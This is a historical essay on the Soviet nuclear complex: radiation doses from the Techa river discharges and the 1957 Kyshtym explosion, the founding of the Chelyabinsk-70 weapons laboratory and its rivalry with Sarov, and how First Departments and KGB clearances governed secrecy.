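Ethnic minorities bore a large share of the harm. Brown says the plant treated the local Bashkirs and Tatars, who are mostly Muslim, as security risks and would not hire them. They therefore had no access to the city's flats and shops, but they made up 40 per cent of the people in the path of the fallout whom researchers later followed.

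### How large were the doses?

Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, reconstructed doses for 48,036 people from the river villages and the fallout strip. They used records of where people had lived and measurements of soil, food and the strontium in villagers' bodies. The doses below are for bone marrow, in milligrays (mGy), a unit of absorbed radiation. An abdominal CT scan gives very roughly 10 mGy.

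| | Techa river | 1957 explosion |
|---|---:|---:|
| People exposed | 29,859 | 23,710 |
| Average dose from inside the body | 294 | 18 |
| Highest dose from inside the body | 6,738 | 298 |
| Average dose from outside the body | 29 | 8 |
| Highest dose from outside the body | 765 | 100 |

By these figures, the routine dumping did much more harm than the famous accident, mainly because the villagers along the river had been drinking water that contained strontium. The body stores strontium in bone as if it were calcium, so it irradiates the marrow for years.

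All the figures are uncertain, and a typical individual marrow dose could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Earlier researchers estimated external doses of 650 to 1,300 mGy in the first villages evacuated in 1957, several times the highest new estimate.

More than 5,500 people received radiation from both the river and the explosion. Shishkina and colleagues describe one person, born in 1943, whom the authorities moved in 1958 from the fallout strip to Russkaya Techa, a village on the contaminated river. Another left Metlino in 1956 for a settlement that the explosion contaminated the following year. Both additional doses were small, but the moves suggest that officials had few clean places to offer or made little effort to find them.

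The evidence of illness is also stronger for the river. *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort* (Davis, Krestinina and colleagues, 2015) found that cancer became more common as the dose rose. Even excluding oesophageal cancer, whose link to dose was unusually strong, the risk increased by about 6 per cent for every 100 mGy. *Uncertainty of stochastic parametric approach to bone marrow dosimetry of 89,90Sr* notes that leukaemia also increased with dose.

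A 50-year follow-up of 21,427 people attributed 26 of 1,039 deaths from solid cancers (2.5 per cent) to radiation from the explosion. But when the follow-up was extended to 2014, the link was no longer statistically significant once people who had also lived along the Techa were excluded. Doctors who examined the evacuees found lower blood counts in the first months but no acute radiation sickness.

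Brown's account is much grimmer. She says that 97 per cent of people in the river communities have at least one chronic health problem. This may be true, but many older people in poor villages have a chronic illness, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much radiation contributed. She also estimates that the plant released a total of 350 million curies, several times as much as Chernobyl. The Techa discharges and the 1957 explosion together account for less than 23 million. Most of her total must therefore be other waste, such as material that went into the ground, and not all of it reached people in the way Chernobyl's fallout did.

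Outsiders can check such claims only because the Soviet doctors kept their files. Western scientists gained access to them in the 1990s, and the US Department of Energy funded joint research from 1994 until it withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how international radiation protection rules still draw on the results.

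### How the explosion became known

The first public account in the West came from Zhores Medvedev, the Soviet biologist who later wrote the study of the atomic Gulag. He had turned down research in the contaminated region because it meant accepting censorship and a ban on publishing. The authorities put him in a psychiatric hospital after he wrote a book about Stalin's favourite biologist, Trofim Lysenko, and later took away his citizenship while he was in London.

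Medvedev (1976) mentioned the disaster in *Two decades of dissidence*, a *New Scientist* article about how Soviet scientists had become politically independent. He seems to have assumed that Western experts already knew about it, but many refused to believe him. He then gathered evidence, helped by research on the contaminated land that censors had begun to let biologists publish in the late 1960s. Colleagues whose names had been missing from the journals for years were suddenly publishing again.

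The Soviet Union denied the story, according to *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (1977), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. An American delegation visiting Soviet nuclear power officials showed them a *New York Times* article about it. The officials said they knew nothing of such incidents and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power stations, according to papers of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. They may have been lying, but some may not have known, because military plutonium belonged to another ministry, which supervised its own safety.

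The Environment & Society Portal writes that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of what had happened by 1960, and that the US government kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. Government laboratories also played down Medvedev's account when it appeared.

An internal CIA memo casts doubt on the "clear picture". A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories, and the memo advised against it. The memo accepted that Medvedev was describing real events but said that some of his conclusions were "clearly in error". Yet it referred to a "nuclear reactor accident", when a waste tank had exploded. The CIA probably knew that something serious had happened near Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map, without being sure what. The recommendation does not prove the motive either,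 though American officials plainly had reasons to avoid a public argument about nuclear waste.

The Soviet government finally admitted the explosion in 1989. Doctors at the Chelyabinsk clinic that treated the exposed villagers had reached their first general conclusions about the explosion's effects in 1975 and were able to publish them in 1990.

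## Chelyabinsk-70: why a second weapons laboratory was built

In July 1954 the heads of the nuclear programme asked Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet prime minister, to approve a second weapons laboratory in the lake country north of Chelyabinsk-40. Until then, every Soviet nuclear warhead had come from one design bureau, KB-11 in Sarov. The new laboratory, NII-1011, opened in 1955. Its closed city became known as Chelyabinsk-70 and is now called Snezhinsk.

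*Во главе науки ядерного центра на Урале* ("Leading the Science of the Nuclear Centre in the Urals"; Vodolaga, Voloshin and Kuznetsov, 2020) reproduces in full the request and the decree issued in response. Rosatom and the laboratory helped produce the book, which combines official documents with affectionate memoirs, so it is more reliable on what the planners wrote than on how well the laboratory did.

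### The reasons, at the time and later

The government had first called for a second laboratory in a decree of 26 March 1954. In the letter of 7 July, the minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, together with Vannikov and Kurchatov, called the new institute a *dublyor* (understudy or backup) of KB-11. They pointed out that Sarov was in the European part of the country and said the new site should be far from the borders. They evidently had an attack in mind, though they did not say so.

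The planners also wanted industrial cities and other nuclear plants nearby. They had considered Siberia but thought it would be hard to recruit people there or keep in touch with the main scientific centres. The site they chose was 1,200 km from Sarov, so a single raid was unlikely to destroy both laboratories. But it was only about 40 km from Chelyabinsk-40, whose plutonium plant an enemy would have had good reason to bomb, so they must have cared about convenience as well as survival.

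A second reason, given in the ministry's founding order of 5 April 1955, was to strengthen work on new types of weapon and train more researchers and designers. Scientific Russia's *В 1955 году основан Российский федеральный ядерный центр* ("The Russian Federal Nuclear Centre Was Founded in 1955") credits the whole idea to Kirill Shchelkin, Khariton's deputy at Sarov. He campaigned for it, but he did not sign the July letter.

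Neither that letter nor the decree of 31 July approving it mentions competition. The evidence for this motive comes from 1987, when Khariton and Georgi Tsyrkov, the head of the ministry's weapons directorate, were both asked why the country had needed a second laboratory. Khariton answered that no field of science could develop intensively as a monopoly, and that a new generation, including Shchelkin, had been ready to work independently. Tsyrkov said that science needed "a competing firm" and that the institute was also a backup in case KB-11 was destroyed. Both men had worked with two laboratories for decades, and may have noticed these benefits only later and then assumed that the founders had foreseen them.

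There may also have been a more personal reason. At a planning meeting in the summer of 1954, Kurchatov proposed Shchelkin as scientific head of the new laboratory and remarked that Sarov had become too cramped for both Shchelkin and Khariton.

The explanation that the Soviet Union was responding to the American example also came later. The United States had opened its second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in September 1952. Vodolaga and colleagues list the fear of falling behind a country with two laboratories among the Soviet motives. *Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) notes the parallel with Livermore, but the parallel does not prove that Soviet planners copied it.

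One practical reason for a second laboratory was to run experiments with more conventional explosive than Sarov could handle. In the spring of 1954 the United States tested six devices in the Pacific, three of them more powerful than 10 megatons. Soviet designers expected that they could match these only by enlarging the type of hydrogen bomb they had tested in 1953, which would have required such experiments. By December they had understood a better method, in which radiation from a fission explosion compresses the main charge. This made the larger experiments much less necessary before the second laboratory had even opened, but the government went ahead with it.

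### From Laboratory B to Chelyabinsk-70

The first staff moved into Site 21, a former sanatorium and hospital on a peninsula in Lake Sungul. From 1946 to 1955 the Interior Ministry ran it as Laboratory B, which studied the biological effects of radiation. Cochran and colleagues call it a *sharashka*. It used camp inmates and specialists brought from Germany, among them the biophysicist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky. Shchelkin took over the house of Nikolaus Riehl, the laboratory's German scientific head, and some of the laboratory's employees stayed to work for the new institute.

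Cochran and colleagues estimate that about one-third of Sarov's scientists moved to the Urals. The first groups arrived in September 1955, while others began working for the new institute while still in Sarov or Moscow. The institute also recruited the best graduates of leading universities. Its first director, Dmitri Vasiliev, had run a factory in the closed city of Sverdlovsk-45.

Shchelkin, the scientific head and chief designer, was an expert on combustion and detonation who had directed much of the experimental work on the first Soviet atomic bomb. His deputy, Yevgeny Zababakhin, was a theoretical physicist who had worked at Sarov on the lighter and more powerful atomic bombs tested in 1951, while the most senior theorists concentrated on the hydrogen bomb.

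Shchelkin nearly lost the lakeside site, according to a story that Vodolaga and colleagues tell without citing a document. Khrushchev announced at a government meeting that he had found the laboratory a new workshop at the Chelyabinsk tractor factory and a share of the city's new flats. Shchelkin replied that nobody could put nuclear bomb production in the middle of a city, and offered to resign. Khrushchev walked out, telling a colleague to give Shchelkin whatever he asked for. The government had already approved the lakeside site, so either Khrushchev was improvising or the story has been embellished over time.

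Soldiers did most of the building. In July 1956 about 10,000 people were working on the city and institute, fewer than a tenth of them civilians. The settlement became a town in May 1957, which is why Bukharin dates its founding to that year. By May 1960 it had about 20,000 inhabitants, according to the *History of the Institute* by the laboratory itself, now called RFNC-VNIITF.

Shchelkin's son Felix recalled how his father and Vasiliev looked after recruits. They met a trainload of young specialists in the middle of the night, fed them and handed out keys to their flats. Shchelkin worried that young bachelors surrounded by forest would soon lose interest in science, so the managers brought in a group of young women who had trained as programmers, nearly all of whom soon married.

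The rivalry with Sarov extended to sport. Slavsky refused to let the city build an indoor swimming pool because Sarov did not have one. According to Felix Shchelkin, the two managers secretly prepared the foundations and waited until Slavsky was away. They then got permission from the head of the Russian republic's parliament and had the walls up by the time Slavsky heard about it.

Recruitment became harder when the Academy of Sciences began building a large research centre in Siberia. Several of the laboratory's theorists and mathematicians applied to move there, and in January 1958 Shchelkin wrote to Khrushchev about the shortage of scientists for weapons work.

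### A very large bomb and many small ones

The ministry's first task for NII-1011 was to work out how powerful a larger version of the old design could be, in case Sarov's upcoming test of the new compression method failed. A wider bomb could have been 70 or even 120 per cent more powerful. Sarov's test succeeded in November 1955, and a commission under Kurchatov recommended the new method for all future hydrogen bombs.

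A month later the ministry asked NII-1011 for a bomb more powerful than any yet tested by either country. The resulting device 202 weighed 26 tonnes and was designed for a full yield of 50 megatons, though the plan was to test it at about 20. It was ready in the autumn of 1956. Officials then postponed the test for fear of fallout over Scandinavia, and in May 1957 the leadership cancelled it. An aircraft carrying such a heavy load was easy to shoot down, and calculations showed that several smaller explosions spread over an area would be more effective than one huge one.

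Sarov used the design documents and many surviving parts of device 202 for the 50-megaton bomb that it tested in October 1961. The space programme also used the parachute system.

Chelyabinsk-70 tested its first nuclear device on 24 September 1957 at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island test site, with a yield of 1.6 megatons. That year the armed forces accepted one of the laboratory's designs as the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb to enter service. The institute was only two years old, but many of its designers had learned the work at Sarov. The laboratory tested 14 devices in 1957 and 1958, and Shchelkin, Zababakhin and four colleagues received a Lenin Prize.

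Shchelkin preferred small warheads. Lev Feoktistov, one of the laboratory's theorists, remembered him asking whether 20 or 50 kilotons would not be enough to paralyse a city as large as Moscow. Khrushchev was enthusiastic about enormous bombs, so a second laboratory provided a place to develop small ones. Chelyabinsk-70 later specialised in warheads for submarine missiles, cruise missiles and artillery shells, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

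Shchelkin retired in 1960, aged 49, because of heart trouble, and Zababakhin led the scientific work until his death in December 1984. In October 1961 the laboratory's new testing department prepared the first Soviet underground nuclear test. By 1990 it had carried out 159 underground tests for defence, plus 90 to develop and use nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. These totals come from Kapustin, Voronov and Golubev's history of the department, *Без права на ошибку* ("No Room for Error", 2015).

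Feoktistov claimed that in the 1970s Chelyabinsk-70 had only a third of Sarov's staff but had designed more than two-thirds of the warheads in service. The staff gap was much smaller by the early 1990s, when Chelyabinsk-70 had 16,000 employees and Sarov about 25,000, according to Cochran and colleagues. Counting warheads also favours a laboratory that specialises in small ones.

### Who judged the designs

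The two Soviet laboratories could publish almost nothing about their weapons. In open science, researchers read their rivals' work and anyone qualified can criticise it, but here the ministry had to arrange the criticism. It also assigned the laboratories' work, and the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved the most important projects.

In 1956, for example, the ministry appointed four commissions to review Device 202. Sakharov, from the rival laboratory at Sarov, chaired the commission on theory, and Yevgeny Negin, another Sarov designer, chaired the one on engineering. A military representative led the third, which checked that the finished device matched its drawings. The fourth dealt with the bomb casing and parachute.

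This outside review was not entirely independent. The other two members of Sakharov's commission were Zababakhin and Yuri Romanov, who had directed the calculations under review. Romanov had also worked on Sakharov's first hydrogen bomb. Very few people in the country both understood the subject and had permission to discuss it, and most of them had once worked together in Sarov.

Later the two laboratories regularly reviewed each other's work. Boris Litvinov, a chief designer at Chelyabinsk-70, said they did this at every stage, from the first idea to the interpretation of test results. Valentin Kuropatenko, a leading mathematician there, recalled fierce arguments over these reviews, followed by revisions and more arguments. Senior designers therefore knew much about the other laboratory's weapons, even though colleagues within Sarov were supposed not to learn secrets they did not need.

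Rival designers have the knowledge and motive to find mistakes that a designer's own colleagues might miss, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. The ministry could overrule both laboratories, while officials judging the missile bureaus often lacked that power. But the ministry's own referees had past ties to the competitors. Tsyrkov, for example, who ran the weapons directorate from 1965 to 1996, had been Shchelkin's first deputy.

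A nuclear test could settle arguments that the reviewers could not. Feoktistov said in 2001 that when the ministry had planned a test for a Chelyabinsk-70 device, Sarov sometimes brought a similar one uninvited. On one occasion Shchelkin supposedly turned his train around and refused to take part. These accounts are based on memory for now, though Feoktistov suggested looking for documents about the incidents in the ministry's archive. Felix Shchelkin thought that the duplicated tests, and Sakharov's estimates of how many people fallout would kill, helped to sour his father's mood in his last years in the job.

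### The duplicate tests of 1962

Sakharov had seen the connection between competition and testing by 1958. That September he took five proposals to Kurchatov, which he lists in his *Memoirs* (page reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023). Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet tests earlier in 1958, and Sakharov wanted it to last at least a year. He also wanted the laboratories to redesign the weapons awaiting tests so that the armed forces could adopt them without testing, and to invest in computers and in experiments that did not need a full explosion.

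Finally, Sakharov proposed abandoning the rule that no device could enter service until it had been tested. Under this rule, if two laboratories developed different versions of a weapon, each had grounds for a test explosion. Kurchatov broadly agreed and flew to Crimea to see Khrushchev, who was on holiday there. Khrushchev rejected the proposals and, according to Sakharov, never fully trusted Kurchatov again. New tests followed within a couple of months, and Sakharov conceded that they were technically "a great success".

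By the autumn of 1962, Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70 had developed similar designs for a thermonuclear weapon. Officials planned to test both and then decide which to adopt, according to sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*. Sakharov thought the two devices were nearly identical and that exploding both would be criminal. In September he tried to prevent the second test.

He failed because, after the first explosion, the organisers secretly brought the second forward so that he would not have time to intervene. When he realised that he could not stop it, he put his head on his desk and wept. He called it "probably the most terrible lesson of my life" and decided to devote himself to ending tests that harmed living things.

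The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* agrees with Sakharov that the test was technically unnecessary. The organisers could have answered that small differences between designs might matter, and that a test was the accepted way to choose. But they had no good reason to hide the date from Sakharov, one of the country's leading weapons designers, and doing so turned secrecy meant for foreign enemies against an internal critic.

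Sakharov estimated that each megaton tested would eventually cause up to 10,000 deaths, far too many to justify even a one-megaton duplicate test to choose between similar bombs. He assumed that even the smallest doses of radiation do some harm, so the true number could be much lower. The duplicate was also a small part of Soviet testing. Chelyabinsk-70 alone tested 30 devices in 1962, and Cochran and colleagues put all Soviet atmospheric tests from 1949 to 1962 at about 257 megatons. On Sakharov's figures, that would mean up to about 2.6 million deaths over thousands of years.

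### Review without a second explosion

Kuropatenko said that competition had cost the country very little and achieved an enormous amount. He was defending his own laboratory, and "very little" is hard to accept when it required a second city, a second set of workshops and thousands more specialists. But the laboratory produced a usable hydrogen bomb within about two years, and it developed small warheads at a time when the country's leader preferred huge ones. Even Khariton, who had the most to lose from a rival, thought the country had been right to create one.

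The best argument for the second laboratory is that the two could review each other's designs, which nobody outside the programme could check. But they could criticise each other's calculations and drawings without testing two versions of the same weapon. The duplicate tests came from the rule that every design had to be proven in an explosion, and the ministry could have limited that rule while keeping both laboratories.

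The fallout problem became much smaller in August 1963, when the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to Sakharov.space, Sakharov persuaded Khrushchev that a partial ban was possible. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on how to monitor them. Both laboratories went on testing underground, where a duplicate test still cost money but normally released far less radioactivity.

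## First Departments and numbered post boxes: secret work in open cities

Fences and forest isolated the designers in Sarov and Snezhinsk, but most people who developed Soviet missiles, aircraft and radar worked in open cities, at institutes whose addresses were post-box numbers. The state had to protect its secrets there by guarding the entrances and controlling which papers each employee could read.

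Post box G-4602, for example, was a research institute in Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania. It had 2,175 employees and designed copying machines for the civilian economy, though one small unit worked on defence contracts. Siddiqi describes a 1987 report in which its managers stated that they produced no weapons or military technology. The institute nevertheless had a bureau of guards, an office for secret papers, a group to stop foreign spies from intercepting telephone calls by radio, and a bureau for classified communications equipment. The managers wrote at length about the danger of intercepted letters, spies among the staff and the growing emigration of Jewish workers to Israel.

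A post-box number hid an organisation's name from strangers, but banks and suppliers still had to know who they were dealing with. *Secrecy and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2010) describes how, in 1949, the Interior Ministry gave its labour camps mailbox numbers for all non-secret letters. The State Bank held the camps' accounts under their real names and refused transfers that gave only a number. Officials could not send the bank a list matching names to numbers, because a camp's location was now a state secret, even though the bank already had it on file. One camp commander noticed that his envelopes carried the mailbox number while the letters inside carried the camp's name, so anyone who saw both learned a state secret.

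Officials drafted solutions for more than a year, but in July 1950 the bank was still charging a 100-rouble penalty for each incorrect debit. A finance official had recommended copying the defence industry's mailbox system, which suggests that the arms plants had found a way to deal with their banks.

### A secret document, from typing to burning

The instructions of March 1948 put each secret department under the head of its organisation and set out how to handle every secret paper. They had 47 pages of rules and nearly 30 pages of forms. Later governments rewrote and lengthened them, but the basic procedure survived until 1991. The instructions were top secret, so, as Harrison points out, officials who handled only papers marked "secret" could not read them.

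Engineers had to send secret reports to a separate "closed" typing pool, which worked in its own room. Its typists could not keep papers in their desks after hours. At the end of the day they handed in every spoiled page, along with the sheets that protected the typewriter rollers, presumably because these sheets could show an impression of the text. The typist noted on the back of the last page how many copies existed and where each was going. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2011) gives an example from the Lithuanian KGB in February 1965. One copy went to Moscow and the other to file no. 236, and the note named both the typist and the official responsible.

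Using the wrong typing pool could cause trouble regardless of a document's content. In the summer of 1969, engineers from an industrial research organisation visited a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages, which the open pool typed. They did not know that a recent order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. The First Department, the office in charge of secret papers, told them to copy out the entire report by hand and have the closed pool retype it. The department agreed to keep the existing pages only after the director pressed hard, and only with a stamp on the back of each page falsely certifying that the closed pool had typed it. Siddiqi takes the story from a 1979 article co-written by Mikhail Agursky, who had left the Soviet Union, and it may have been embellished.

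Once a report was ready, the First Department entered it in a ledger and locked it away. The storeroom had to have strong doors, reliable locks, and barred or shuttered windows, and outsiders needed permission to enter. Employees who wanted the report signed for it and were responsible for it until they brought it back. At the end of the day, staff returned all secret papers to the safes and put seals on the safes and the door. If the report went to another institute, the sender logged it out, a special courier carried it, and the recipient logged it in. Officials sometimes saved time by carrying papers themselves, and some lost them on the way, occasionally after drinking.

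In important offices, two people counted all the secret papers every month and signed a statement that none was missing. When the head of a secret department changed, the old and new heads made a complete list of its papers. At one department of the Lithuanian KGB in June 1965, the files on this list came to 1,400 pages, and the ledgers of incoming and outgoing letters came to 2,600.

A missing document could occupy an institute for months. On 27 September 1954 an engineer at NII-88, the missile institute near Moscow where Korolev then worked, found that two copies of a report on testing a guidance system had disappeared from his briefcase. He broke the rules by waiting a week before telling the First Department, which waited another five days before telling the KGB. Both had reason to be frightened, because a decree of June 1947 had made it a crime to lose a secret document through carelessness,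 and the state prosecutor had publicised long prison sentences for it in a draft article for *Pravda*.

A commission then worked out what had been in the report and found that none of it was secret. But the report was stamped secret, so the ministry insisted that the staff keep looking. They searched NII-88 and at least three other institutes that autumn but never found it. The ministry's chief assured the Party's Central Committee that he had strengthened the leadership of the First Department.

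Officials eventually archived or burned each secret document. Two or more of them chose the papers that had no further use, burned them and signed a certificate. Destruction was the weakest point in the system, because an official could hide a theft or loss by recording the paper as burned. In 1949 investigators at Gosplan, the state planning agency, found that an official from its secret department had 33 documents at home that the records listed as destroyed.

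First Departments were used to guarding paper, and new office machines caused them difficulties. When photocopiers reached Soviet offices in the late 1970s, users had to fill in forms confirming that the material they wanted to copy was not secret. Before public holidays, the First Department covered and sealed each copier in case someone crept in to print anti-Soviet leaflets. Desktop computers arrived in the 1980s. An engineer from Leningrad, whose memoir Siddiqi uses, recalled that for a while the First Department went on sealing copiers and printers but left the computers alone, because no paper came out of them.

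### How an engineer got a clearance

The director of every institute drew up, in agreement with the KGB, a list of jobs that required access to secrets. It included department heads and senior engineers, but also typists, laboratory assistants and some manual workers. The permission was called a *dopusk*, or clearance. Form 1 gave access to papers "of special importance", Form 2 to top secret papers and Form 3 to secret ones. Form 4, introduced in 1965, was the only one that did not need the KGB's approval.

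Lezina, in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, reconstructs the clearance procedure from KGB orders. An engineer applying for Form 2 clearance in the mid-1970s gave the personnel department an autobiography, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives. The department added a letter explaining why the engineer needed access and passed the file to the First Department, which made its own check before sending the file to the KGB.

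KGB officers then searched security and police records wherever the applicant had lived or worked in the previous five years, or in the previous year for Form 3. They could also question informers and collect references from neighbours and colleagues. They looked more closely at people who had changed jobs or homes often, moved from one defence plant to another, or written to foreigners without an obvious reason. If the applicant or a relative had been abroad on business or knew people in capitalist countries, the officers also consulted the records of the foreign intelligence service.

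The secrecy rules of 1972 gave these grounds for refusal:

- a conviction for an especially dangerous state crime, or continued contact with a close relative who had one;
- contact with relatives in capitalist countries, or with foreigners for reasons other than work;
- past emigration, by the applicant or a family member;
- foreign citizenship or statelessness, unless the person had special permission;
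- mental illness that left the person not responsible for their actions;
- "immoral acts" that might lead to the loss or disclosure of secrets;
- a finding by the KGB that access was "undesirable".

The KGB could reject anyone it found "undesirable", so it hardly needed the rest of the list. It could also make exceptions for people with convictions, foreign contacts or a history of emigration. In Lithuania, where many qualified people had been deported or had relatives in the West, about 600 of the 12,000 people with Forms 1 and 2 in 1988 had something compromising on file. The authorities overlooked it because these people were useful, as Sakharov was at Sarov, but the KGB could still use the information against them later.

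Nobody was allowed to tell applicants that the KGB had refused them clearance, so managers had to invent another reason for not hiring them. At especially important plants, managers also looked for pretexts to dismiss employees who had lost their clearance, because Soviet law did not make this grounds for dismissal. Memoirs and interviews suggest that most people guessed the truth. Research by Saulius Grybkauskas, cited by Harrison, found that about 7 per cent of applicants in Lithuania were unsuccessful in 1973 and again in 1981. That figure leaves out people who never applied. Grybkauskas also found that some employees avoided promotion so that the KGB would not look into their past.

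Successful applicants signed a secrecy pledge and got a pay supplement. They also had to avoid foreigners outside work, and the clearance could stop them from travelling abroad. Clearance was never permanent, and an engineer who married had to go through the checks again. From 1972, so did an engineer whose close relative went abroad. A relative's application to emigrate could end an engineer's career. Lezina compares this to hostage-taking, because each member of a family depended on the political record of the others.

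### Who actually worked for the KGB

Many Soviet employees believed that the KGB staffed the First Departments. So did good foreign scholars. The British economist Alec Nove wrote that large enterprises had a secret department "staffed by secret police", a remark that Harrison and Zaksauskienė (2013), in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, quote as typical of the textbooks. Lezina shows that this was generally wrong. Several different groups handled secrecy at a defence institute, and they had different employers:

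| Group | Main work | Usual staff |
|---|---|---|
| First Department | Keeping and issuing secret papers; first check on applicants | Employees of the institute, with Party members in charge |
| Regime unit, from 1965 | Guards, passes and the protection of secret products | Employees of the institute |
| Deputy director for regime | Managing the First Department, regime unit, cipher office, guards and fire service | A KGB officer working undercover in a civilian job |
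| KGB officers assigned to the site | Running informers; from 1962, also deciding on higher clearances | Serving KGB officers |

It was easy to mistake the First Department for part of the KGB. The KGB had to approve the head of every First Department, and it recruited many informers from the staff. In 1972 the head of counter-intelligence complained that this was a poor use of informers, since people who worked with secret papers could not meet foreigners or go abroad, but local officers kept recruiting them. The deputy director could recruit informers too. Ordinary engineers saw the First Department every day and the KGB officer rarely, so the two must have looked to them like one organisation.

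According to a KGB textbook that Lezina uses, the deputy directors appeared at nuclear sites in 1947, at missile plants in 1955 and at the remaining defence plants in 1963. Siddiqi writes that all defence-related offices had them by the mid-1950s, but the example he cites, a July 1955 directive from a collection on the missile forces, also fits the textbook's date for missile plants. The 1963 date for the rest of the industry is therefore probably right.

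Even bakeries, dairies, sewing factories and state farms had First Departments, because they also received some secret instructions and had to store them separately from other papers.

### Why the system kept growing

A master list approved by the Soviet government determined what counted as secret. It had 12 sections in 1926, 14 in 1947, 17 in 1956, 79 in 1959 and 146 in 1980. Some of this growth may have come from dividing old subjects more finely, but the range of subjects did widen. The early lists dealt largely with military and economic information. By the 1980s, ministries were also classifying accidents and fires, their total numbers of fatal injuries at work, and their latest achievements in science and technology.

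The government had published the first three lists, but from 1959 the lists were secret, so most people had to guess what they could say. The censorship office had its own secret list of banned topics, which had reached 183 pages by 1987. Siddiqi notes that people who had never seen it tended to assume that more was forbidden than was the case. The secrecy manual also grew, from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987, not counting its forms.

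In 1960 senior KGB officers complained that mass checks often became "an empty formality" and ordered fewer of them. That September, however, the government made the KGB run clearance checks on everyone employed at especially important plants, including people who never saw secret material. In January 1977 Andropov, the head of the KGB, wrote that officials were not reviewing old classifications, so the volume of secret material kept rising and unnecessary restrictions were harming science. He called for a new master list. The new list appeared almost four years later and was nearly twice as long as the 1959 list.

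This was probably because officials were punished for revealing a secret but not for classifying something harmless. Each department could add to its own list, but removing an item meant persuading someone to take responsibility.

By the mid-1980s the KGB was making up to 2.5 million checks a year. Records from Lithuania show how many people held clearances at individual workplaces, all of them approved by the KGB:

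| Workplace | Year | Employees | Cleared | Share | Forms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vilnius institute for radio-measuring devices | 1987 | 1,997 | 891 | 45% | 247 |
| Vilnius institute of electrography (post box G-4602) | 1986 | 2,175 | 702 | 32% | 191 |
| Nuklon microchip plant, Šiauliai | 1986 | about 4,200 | 1,253 | 30% | 68 |
| Vilnius plant for radio-measuring devices | 1987 | 4,340 | 1,006 | 23% | 195 |
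| Šiauliai television plant | 1986 | 6,237 | 1,196 | 19% | 178 |

The television plant had the lowest share in these records, 14 per cent in 1981. Nuklon made no officially secret products, though the Defence Ministry ordered more than half its microchips. At all five places, most cleared workers had only Form 3 clearance.

These shares are high, but the system was not unusually large for a military power. Harrison estimates that about 27,000 people in Lithuania had clearances in 1979, or 0.8 per cent of the population, compared with 1.5 per cent in the United States in 2011. But Lithuania had relatively little arms industry, so the figure for the whole Soviet Union was probably higher. In the early 1980s the KGB issued 30,000 to 40,000 clearances a year in the Lviv region of Ukraine, compared with about 8,000 in Lithuania.

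### Did it protect secrets?

The KGB's own audits of February 1988 are the best evidence that many of these clearances were unnecessary. One examined what specialists who travelled abroad knew, and found that more than 70 per cent of those with Forms 1 and 2 had no contact with state secrets. In the Ulyanovsk region, officers went through a card index of 30,000 people with access to secrets, found that 26 per cent had nothing to do with secret work, and destroyed 7,860 cards.

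Unnecessary clearances took up investigators' time and put people who knew no secrets under the same restrictions as those who did. This could benefit the KGB, because control over clearances let it decide who became a manager or senior engineer. Lezina argues that political control was the clearance system's main function in practice.

In 1986, the Ukrainian KGB's officers responsible for the economy covered 2,413 workplaces. The Ukrainian KGB opened 298 files that year on anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda, compared with 10 on suspected espionage and 3 on the transfer of state secrets. A KGB chief in Vilnius said in October 1985 that 85 per cent of the reports his industrial group investigated concerned "ideological sabotage", including nationalist remarks, links with the church, underground video showings and young people's taste for Western records.

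The small number of espionage cases may be partly because the controls frightened people off. The Ukrainian officers reported five instances in which they stopped employees who wanted to pass secrets to foreign intelligence services. But the figures cannot include spies the KGB failed to notice, such as Adolf Tolkachev, a Moscow radar engineer who got round the controls on documents for years. Deterrence also does not explain why there were so many political cases, or why counter-intelligence officers spent so much time on records and videotapes.

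### What secrecy cost

In August 1990 a committee of the Soviet parliament heard that unjustified secrecy was costing the country 30 to 40 billion roubles a year, about as much as the state spent on education and health. Pyotr Nikulin, a retired KGB colonel, later put the figure at 40 to 60 billion. Lezina's account gives no method for either estimate, and it is unclear whether they cover wages, lost trade, duplicated research or all of these. Soviet prices were also a poor guide to value, and reformers in 1990 had strong reason to choose a large number. The estimates show that some well-placed people thought the losses were enormous, but they are too unreliable to use as measurements.

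Harrison compares secrecy to a turnover tax, which a government collects every time goods change hands. Each time a secret paper moved, someone had to log it, carry it, sign for it and lock it up. A decree sent to every factory in a ministry could require this work hundreds of times. Unlike an ordinary tax, secrecy raised no money, because the labor it took was all spent on handling the papers. The ledgers and certificates were also secret, so each new secret document created several more that officials had to register, count and eventually burn.

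To estimate the burden, Harrison sorted the titles of the Lithuanian KGB's surviving management files by subject. Of the files from 1954 to 1982, 34 per cent were about looking after secret papers, more than any other subject, including surveillance of the economy and the pursuit of political opponents. In 1973 the Lithuanian KGB handled about 1.3 million secret items in its offices, not counting its First Department. That was roughly 1,000 items per employee, or four each working day.

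The 34 per cent figure could be too low, since officials seem to have burned most of the correspondence ledgers. It is also a share of files rather than of working hours or money, so a thick policy report counts the same as a list of burned papers. Harrison warns that applying the figure to the rest of the state assumes that other organisations were about as secretive as the KGB. A design bureau might have been nearly as secretive, but a civilian enterprise such as a dairy would not have been. No one has made a similar calculation for a weapons institute.

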